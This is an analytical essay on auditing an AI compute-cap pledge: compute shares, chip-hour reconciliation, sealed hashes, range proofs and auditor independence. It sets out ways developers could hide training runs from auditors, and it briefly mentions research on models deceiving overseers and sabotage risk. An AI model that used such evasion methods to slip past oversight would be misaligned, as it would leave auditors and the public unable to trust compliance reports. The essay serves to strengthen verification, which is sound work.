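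Companies in many other industries relied on this safe harbour. Both agencies withdrew it in 2023, after Justice Department officials argued that modern software could extract useful information from old, aggregated data. The withdrawal left companies less certain which exchanges the agencies will challenge, but it did not make such exchanges illegal. The old conditions are still a useful test of how well a total hides its contributors' figures.

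If five developers each used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, each would have a 20% share and the auditor could publish the total. If one of them then increased its use to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, it would account for half the total, and an auditor following the rule would have to withhold the figure. Members would then get no total for the period in which a developer had broken the cap. They could infer from the missing total that one developer had used much more than the others, but not whether it had exceeded the cap.

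Real developers might fail the test even without a breach. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If the five used 45%, OpenAI's share of their total was between 22% and 33%. These figures include the compute used to serve customers, so the shares of training compute could be quite different. Adding several Chinese developers to the group would make it easier to stay below 25%, but would require an international agreement.

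The cluster of 100,000 H100 chips described earlier could complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP in three months. An industry total that followed the old three-month rule could therefore show the pace of training, but would be useless as an early warning.

Companies have reason to worry about antitrust law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the antitrust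 experts who answered the Chamber's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The suit concerns public statements about slowing down, not shared data. But if companies exchanged figures to check one another's restraint, plaintiffs could cite the exchange as evidence of an agreement. Companies would probably be safer if a law required them to report to a government agency that then published the total.

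California already has a similar arrangement. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the serious safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Neither report has to cover compute, but the state could add a compute total without creating a new body. It would have to decide when to withhold that total, because SB 53's stricter duties apply to very few companies, which could still identify one another if their names were removed.

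### Anthropic's shares of research compute

A single developer can publish shares of its own compute without consulting its competitors. Anthropic did this on September 17, 2026, days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research the company's AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic says it included compute allocation because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

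In the week of July 13–20, 2026, safety research took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development. News reports disagree about what a second figure for that week, about 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven work, meaning research carried out by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes it as the share of AI-driven research compute that went to safety. If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven work was still a small part of Anthropic's research. If IT之家 is right, the figure does not show how large that part was, only that it was more focused on safety than the rest. A pledge that uses shares therefore has to state what each one is a percentage of.

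The 12% is also separate from Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led about 26% of its AI research and development in August. For that estimate, the company sorted its work into tasks and graded how much of each the AI did, so a task could add a lot to the estimate while using little compute.

Anthropic considers the 6% a conservative estimate because it excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the compute for classifiers that screen for misuse. According to IT之家, Anthropic also noted that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share does not measure the company's overall safety effort. For example, a team that spends a month studying how a model could deceive its overseers may use almost no compute.

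A single week is also a poor sample. If Anthropic had been pretraining a large model that week, the safety share would have been smaller than in a quiet week, even if the safety work had not changed. A developer that could choose which week to report could pick a flattering one. Anthropic calls the measurements a prototype and accepts that companies would need a common method and independent verification before anyone could compare their figures. It plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor its figures.

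Shares like these could help verify promises about how a developer uses its compute. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share that AI research agents can use. The shares cannot show whether any run exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

### Dean and Larsen's proposal

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published in November 2026 by Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, describes how regular reports of this kind could support a slowdown. It proposes that developers publish how they divide all their compute, have an auditor verify it, and then move compute away from work that makes AI more capable. The table shows the paper's two example reports, which are for hypothetical companies.

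| Use of compute | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research includes training more capable models, running experiments to improve algorithms, generating and filtering data, and using AI in-house for any of those purposes. It also includes work that helps both safety and capabilities. Idle compute covers spare chips, downtime, and new equipment the company has not started using.

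To produce the report, a developer would log every job on its chips, recording who started it, the type of chip and the number of chip-hours. For research jobs, it would also record the code, the data and any AI agents the job started. People and AI systems would then classify the jobs, and the developer would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as hours on an H100. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the result every two weeks, with the conversion rates and an estimate of the error.

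Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, which the developer would choose at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a fraction f of the compute in that category really belonged to capabilities research, the chance that at least one of 30 samples would come from it is

1 − (1 − f)^30

This chance is 96% if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, and 45% if a fiftieth is. A reader would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description, so the chance of catching it would be lower. Publishing these descriptions would harm the developer less than describing its capabilities research, because rivals would learn mainly about its safety projects.

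The labels matter because no sharp line separates safety from capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies are willing to adjust or relabel their projects. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would achieve that, but would leave no room to move compute into safety research or serving customers. They therefore allow some exclusions, but would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI. They care little about how small activities are classified, because misclassifying one barely changes the total.

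Dean and Larsen call the basic version of their proposal "not sufficiently robust to verify an AI slowdown", since a real slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They worry particularly about companies doing research on outside compute that the logs don't cover, or describing capabilities work as something else. Both can happen without an explicit lie, if staff gradually learn which descriptions keep a project out of the restricted category. An executive could also deceive the auditor, or a group of employees could hide work from the company's leaders.

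Dean and Larsen think additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even when companies try hard to cheat. This is an estimate for a system that nobody has built yet, and they published the proposal quickly because they considered it urgent. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that auditors have to confirm both that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims and that the company has no other compute. Even a perfectly classified log would not help auditors rule out other compute.

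The reports should also appear where false statements have consequences. Dean and Larsen would start with the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish, and later move to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They expect this to improve internal checking too, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure of figures they could be punished for getting wrong.

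### A cap on a share and a cap on a run

Lifland prefers limits on research compute to limits that only delay training runs. If a company's researchers keep improving their methods while large runs are on hold, unused improvements accumulate. The company could apply them all at once when training resumes, causing a sudden jump in capability, or a rival could steal them in the meantime. A cap on the size of each run does not solve this problem, because a company can do a lot of research in runs well below the cap.

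But a report of company shares cannot be used to verify a cap on single runs. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a quarter on compute, which buys 5 billion chip-hours at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s. If the chips are H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, they can perform about 7 × 10^27 FLOP in that quarter. A run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP would break the cap in the running example while using 2.2% of the company's compute for the quarter. If Dean and Larsen's 6% error is a share of all the company's compute, an error of that size could hide two such runs and most of a third. The calculation is rough, because spending covers more than renting chips and newer chips do more work per dollar, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the conclusion.

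The random samples might not include the run either. If it were hidden in the "other research" category, which takes 4% of compute in the first illustrative report, it would make up more than half of that category and would almost certainly turn up among 30 samples. But a careful cheat would report it as idle compute or as serving customers, where the proposal does not call for project samples.

A company could also keep to a limit on the share of its compute used for capabilities research and still train a very large model. Under a 15% limit, the company above could use 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP on this research in a quarter and put nearly all of it into one run. Pledge members who care about both the size of runs and the pace of research would need both limits.

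A limit on a share also weakens as a company grows. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year, which they regard as time to set up something more durable. A company that starts at 64% would have to cut its capabilities compute by about three-quarters. If its total compute then grows fourfold a year, 15% of the new total will equal 60% of the original total after 12 months, almost as much as the company used for capabilities before the cap. At threefold growth, it would return to its starting level in about 16 months. To hold research steady, the members would therefore have to lower the cap every year or limit the absolute amount of capabilities compute.

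A developer can also lower the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research without doing less research, by renting more chips to serve customers. If the share is 64% and the developer doubles its total compute by adding only chips that serve customers, the share falls to 32%. An outsider who saw only the shares might think the developer had halved its research.

### From a share to an amount

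Rivals who know the total can convert a share into an amount. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. If Anthropic reported the illustrative 64% for capabilities research, rivals could calculate that it spent about $6.4 billion on that research in the quarter, or about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP on the assumptions above. The 19% for serving customers would come to $1.9 billion. Someone who also knew the company's revenue could estimate its profit margin, which would help large customers negotiate prices.

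Some rivals may already know part of the total. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google competes with Anthropic and supplies it with chips, so Google can compare a published share with its own billing records.

Frequent reports would also reveal changes in plans. Spending of $10 billion a quarter is about $1.5 billion a fortnight. If the capabilities share rose by six percentage points between two reports and total spending stayed the same, the increase would be about $92 million, enough to rent nearly 140,000 H100s for the fortnight. Rivals would suspect that a large training run had started. To avoid this, a developer could give the exact share to its auditor every two weeks and publish only whether it was below the agreed limit, or publish a quarterly average.

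Shares within research, like Anthropic's 6%, hide the amounts better. A rival that does not know how much of the $10 billion went to research cannot work out how much went to safety. The amount would be $120 million if research took a fifth of the total, and $480 million if it took four-fifths.

Outsiders can narrow this down using other estimates. From press reports of Anthropic's own projections, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so research took about 60% of the two combined. If that proportion still held, 6% for safety would be about $360 million a quarter. The proportion may well have changed as customer numbers grew, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a third or more.

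Shares of research compute alone are also less useful to the other members of a pledge. If Anthropic moved compute from customers to research and kept the same split between safety and capabilities, it would still report 6%, even though its capabilities research had grown. A report can show that a developer is slowing down only if it covers all of the developer's compute, but rivals who can estimate that total could then also estimate the size of its research programme.

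## Checking a report without publishing the exact figure

Flags, ranges and shares are only as reliable as the exact records behind them. An auditor who sees those records in confidence must make sure they are complete and that the developer can't change them later.

### What the auditor checks

The auditor has to work out how much compute the largest run in the developer's records used and make sure that no larger run was left out.

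For a run it knows about, the auditor needs the log of every job on the chips and the model's configuration, which gives the parameters, tokens and number format. It can then calculate the total separately from the model and from the hardware, and ask about any large difference. It also needs the list of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Chips fail and engineers change their minds, so a long run usually consists of many jobs, each starting from a checkpoint that an earlier job saved. The auditor can add up the whole run by following the checkpoints back to the beginning, even if the developer split it into stages to make each one look small.

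The auditor starts from the chips to find missing runs. Suppose a developer owns 80,000 H100s and rents another 40,000 for a 90-day quarter. The table compares the chip-hours the developer had with those it can account for.

| | Millions of chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Owned chips | 172.8 |
| Rented chips | 86.4 |
| **Available** | **259.2** |
| Largest training run (5 × 10^25 FLOP) | 34.7 |
| Other training and experiments | 71.5 |
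| Serving customers | 118.0 |
| Repairs and idle time | 27.0 |
| **Explained** | **251.2** |
| **Unexplained** | **8.0** |

At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. The unexplained 8 million chip-hours could therefore account for only about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and adding all of it to the largest run would still leave that run well under the cap.

The gap here is 3% of the total. At a company with 5 billion chip-hours a quarter, a gap of that percentage could hide two runs at the cap. The pledge should therefore set the permitted gap in chip-hours rather than as a percentage, perhaps at half of what a breach would take.

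A developer could also hide a training run by labelling it as customer use. The 118 million chip-hours for serving customers would be enough for a training run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The auditor can compare those chip-hours with the number of tokens the company sold and check how steadily the chips were used. Customer traffic rises and falls during the day, while a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks.

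Chips missing from the inventory are harder to find. Financial auditors often write directly to a company's bank instead of relying on the company's own statements. A compute auditor could ask chip sellers and cloud providers what they supplied, and check the answers against the developer's payments and its data centres' power use. At $2 per chip-hour, 69 million chip-hours cost about $139 million, which would be hard to miss in the accounts. But an investor or a partner company could pay the bill, so the auditor also needs to ask about compute that other companies provided.

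### What the auditor signs

After a clean audit, the auditor could sign a statement like this: "Between 1 January and 31 March, the developer did not start, continue or finish any run that exceeded 10^26 FLOP under the agreed counting rule. We received every record we asked for. The chip-hours we could not explain were within the permitted gap." The last sentence shows readers how thorough the check was without revealing how many chips the developer has.

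The wording should also make clear how much work the auditor did. Under international auditing standards, an auditor who has done a lighter review says only that nothing came to their attention to suggest an error. An auditor who had seen only a summary could honestly say this even if the developer had broken the cap. Members should insist on the stronger form, in which the auditor gives a positive opinion that the statement is correct.

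An auditor that couldn't get the records it needed should be free to publish "unable to confirm" without the developer's permission. Otherwise a developer could obstruct the audit and then block the only public sign that it had done so.

### Who chooses the auditor

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have already told the White House that each will hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the same date, they will form internal teams to monitor model safety and publish a timetable for technical safety controls. They promise to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

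The commitments don't mention training compute. Adding it to the auditors' duties would probably be easier than sending in a second team, but six auditors could each use a different counting rule unless the pledge specified one for all of them.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

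Such a ban would stop one team from auditing every member of a pledge, though one auditing firm could still send separate teams that followed the same instructions. Evaluators already have ways to limit leaks. For example, METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation.

A compute audit should cause fewer arguments over what to publish than a general safety review. Another of Reuters' sources said the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what labs consider crucial intellectual property, which leads to disputes and redactions. With a threshold flag, the members can agree on the exact wording of each possible verdict before the auditor sees anything.

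Who chooses and pays an auditor can affect how accurately the auditor reports. In 2013 Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Many of those auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. A compute cap creates the same temptation to report a figure just below the limit. Members of an agreement that sets a cap could likewise pay into a common fund and assign auditors at random.

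### What a reader can conclude from a redacted audit

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a good example of an audit with wide access and little published evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal training data, scores for unreleased models and time with researchers from August 12 to October 29, but could decline individual requests. The data included training compute in each domain, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

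Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR saw Anthropic's compute data and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the company's faster progress. It published that conclusion but not the data, as an auditor would under a pledge.

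Earlier redactions removed much less. METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, counted five redactions, and considered whether Anthropic had labelled each one properly and whether any affected METR's disagreements with the report. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, METR said that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can rely on a verdict much more safely when the reviewer makes a statement like that.

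Redactions don't make the auditor worse at catching a false report, but they make it harder for readers to judge the auditor. Suppose a proper audit would catch 95% of false "no" answers, and an improper one would catch none. In the running example, where 15% of rivals have broken the cap, a reader who is sure the audit was proper would put the chance of a breach after a confirmed "no" at 0.9%. A reader who is only 90% sure would put it at 2.5%, and one who is 60% sure at 7%.

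*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that when evaluators publish only a high-level judgement, outsiders can't tell whether they investigated well, and companies can more easily get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra is mainly concerned with the risk of losing control of AI, where companies' claims are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly. A claim that no run exceeded 10^26 FLOP is much more precise, and an auditor can publish its whole method for checking it, including the types of record it used and how it chose jobs to inspect, while keeping the figures secret.

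A true threshold statement can still mislead. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. In the private version of its report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor limited to a yes-or-no verdict could not have raised this concern. With a second threshold below the cap, an auditor could at least report that a training run came close to the cap.

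An audit's value also depends on what the auditor was allowed to investigate. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. Goyal and colleagues also trained small neural networks to act as auditors. When the task was to detect that a developer had replaced a model's real response with a false one, access to the model's inner workings helped most. Compute records are a different kind of evidence, but an auditor who suspects that someone has falsified a summary will similarly need the raw logs behind it.

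Audits also differ in how much control the developer has over the auditor's text. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft before METR approved the final version. Under a pledge, a developer should be able to remove a secret from the auditor's statement but not reword the verdict.

### Sealing the figure

An audit takes weeks, and a developer could use that time to adjust its figures. A sealed record prevents this. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

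A developer could seal its figure like this:

1. It writes down the figure in an agreed format, with the dates of the run and the version of the counting rule.
2. It adds a long random number.
3. It runs the text through the hash function and publishes the fingerprint.
4. It gives the text and the random number to the auditor in confidence.
5. The auditor calculates the fingerprint itself and confirms that it matches the published one.

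If the developer ever publishes the text and the random number, anyone can recompute the fingerprint. If the developer had changed 1.6 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 in the meantime, the new fingerprint would not match the original.

Without the random number, rivals could find the figure by guessing. There are 90 values with two significant digits in each power of ten, from 1.0 to 9.9, so there are only 270 between 10^24 and 10^27. A rival that knew the format and the dates could calculate all 270 fingerprints and find the match in less than a second. Even trying every possible date would not take an ordinary computer long. A 128-bit random number has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. At a billion billion guesses per second, trying them all for one figure would take about ten trillion years.

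A dishonest developer could seal several different figures and later open whichever one suited it. The pledge should therefore allow only one sealed record per developer per quarter, listing every run above some small size. Putting all the runs in one record also stops rivals from learning how many there were by counting fingerprints. The developer should give the random number to the auditor, because it could otherwise avoid opening the record by claiming to have lost the number.

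### Proving that a sealed figure is under the cap

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With a suitable kind of seal, a developer can prove that its hidden figure is no higher than the cap. One such seal, which Torben Pedersen published in 1991, has the form

S = g^x × h^r

where x is the figure, r is a random number, and g and h are fixed public values. The calculation uses a special kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backwards from S to x.

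Suppose x is in units of 10^24 FLOP, so a run of 5 × 10^25 has x = 50 and the cap is 100. Anyone can turn the seal on x into a seal on the gap between the run and the cap:

g^100 / S = g^(100 − x) × h^(−r)

The developer now has to prove that the gap, 100 − x, isn't negative. It writes the gap as a sum of numbers chosen from 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Here the gap is 50, which is 32 + 16 + 2. The developer seals a 1 for each number it used and a 0 for each it didn't, then proves that every seal contains either a 0 or a 1, without showing which. Anyone can combine the seven seals and check that they add up to the gap. If the run had used 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the gap would be −60, and no sum of those numbers is negative, so the developer couldn't produce a valid proof.

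This technology is mature. The cryptocurrency Monero uses similar proofs to show that hidden payment amounts are not negative. In 2018 Benedikt Bünz and colleagues published Bulletproofs, a version whose proof for a 64-bit number takes up less than a kilobyte.

However, the proof covers only the number that the developer sealed. As with a secretly calculated industry total, a false number would pass, and so would an accurate figure for one run if the developer left out a bigger one. A proof on its own is therefore no better evidence of compliance than an unchecked "no".

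The proof becomes useful once an auditor has confirmed the sealed figure. If the members later lower the cap to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer can prove without another audit that its audited run was under the new cap. It can also prove that the figure falls within a range without publishing the exact number. Multiplying several developers' seals gives a seal on their total, so members could check an industry total too.

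Hardware could eventually do part of the auditor's job. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that countries can't yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious work. One scheme would install purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and analyse its confidential records in a separate data centre that both sides had inspected. The sealed figure could then come from measurements of the chips instead of the developer's own logs, though someone would still have to look for chips outside the system. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the government and industry form a consortium to develop such tools and build a fully verifiable data centre.

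### Penalties and protection for staff

Audits will miss some false reports, so the penalty for getting caught also matters. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. If a developer wrote the pledge into its framework, as Dean and Larsen suggest doing for compute shares, a false "no" could break the law. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 1% of the $139 million it would cost to rent the chips for a training run at the cap. If a lying developer had a 90% chance of getting caught, and would lose everything it hoped to gain from the lie if caught, the fine would deter only lies worth less than $9 million.

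The pledge could set larger penalties by contract, for example by requiring each member to deposit money that it would lose if it filed a false report. Personal liability may deter executives more. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of US public companies have had to certify financial reports, and knowingly signing a false certificate can lead to up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if wilful. A voluntary pledge can't impose prison sentences, but a law could require a similar signature on compute reports.

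Staff are sometimes the only people who know about a hidden run. If 50 people know that a report is false and each has an independent 3% chance of telling the auditor, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 78%

With only ten people it is 26%. The true chances are probably lower, because colleagues influence one another and a developer planning to cheat would choose people it trusted. Some engineers may also not realise that anything is wrong, for example because they worked on one stage of a run and don't know the total. Developers should therefore show the counting rule and each published statement to everyone who works on training.

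Existing protections wouldn't cover all of these people. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a violation of the law or a serious danger from catastrophic risk. An engineer who maintained the chips and reported a broken promise between companies might not qualify. IFP recommends that Congress pass AI whistleblower protections, but members of a pledge could act before then by promising not to punish anyone who contacts the auditor in good faith and exempting such reports from their confidentiality agreements.

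### A combined scheme

A pledge could combine all of these tools. Suppose a developer completes its largest run, of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, between 1 January and 31 March. The pledge sets a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a second threshold of 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The run stays below both the lower line and the cap. The developer would have had to warn the auditor before the run passed the lower line, and the other members before it passed the cap. On 7 April the developer publishes "below 7 × 10^25" for the quarter, signed by its chief executive, and a sealed record of the exact figures for all its runs. On 15 June the auditor publishes its verdict and confirms that the sealed figures match the developer's records. A year after the quarter ended, the developer publishes the range from 10^25 to 10^26, with a proof that the sealed figure for its largest run lies within that range.

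The two-line flag reveals 1.0 bits on average, and the range adds about 0.6 bits a year later. An exact figure would reveal about 7 bits.

The next table applies the assurance formula to 1,000 rivals, 150 of which have broken the cap. For simplicity, it treats any answer below the cap as a "no". The detection rates are guesses, and each applies only to the false answers still undetected.

| Step | Assumption | False "no" answers left | Chance of a breach after a "no" |
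|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | All violators would lie | 150 | 15% |
| Signed flag | 30% of violators refuse to sign a false statement | 105 | 11% |
| Audit | 90% of the hidden runs used chips the auditor knows about, and it spots 90% of those | 20 | 2.3% |
| Staff reports | Staff expose a third of the rest | 13 | 1.5% |
| Range after a year | Outside estimates contradict a tenth of the rest | 12 | 1.4% |

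The sealed record has no row of its own because it works through the audit. It stops developers from changing their figures once they learn what the auditor found. The delayed range adds very little assurance and mainly shows the public how training compute is growing.

The scheme as a whole stops or exposes 92% of false answers, slightly less than the 94% needed to bring the chance of a breach down to 1%. Deterrence could make up the difference, since the chance of a breach would fall to about 0.6% if the risk of exposure put off half of would-be violators.

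The result depends heavily on whether the auditor finds all the chips. If 30% of the hidden runs, rather than 10%, used chips the auditor didn't know about, the final chance of a breach would almost double, to 2.7%. The checks may also fail together, because a developer that secretly rents chips will probably tell very few of its staff about them.

Timing is also a weakness, because between 7 April and 15 June the other members have only the signed flag, with an 11% chance of a breach. An auditor already working inside the company could check the logs as they came in and cut that wait to days. Developers worried about leaks may resist this, but it would be more useful than a longer audit in June to members that have to decide quickly whether to keep holding back.
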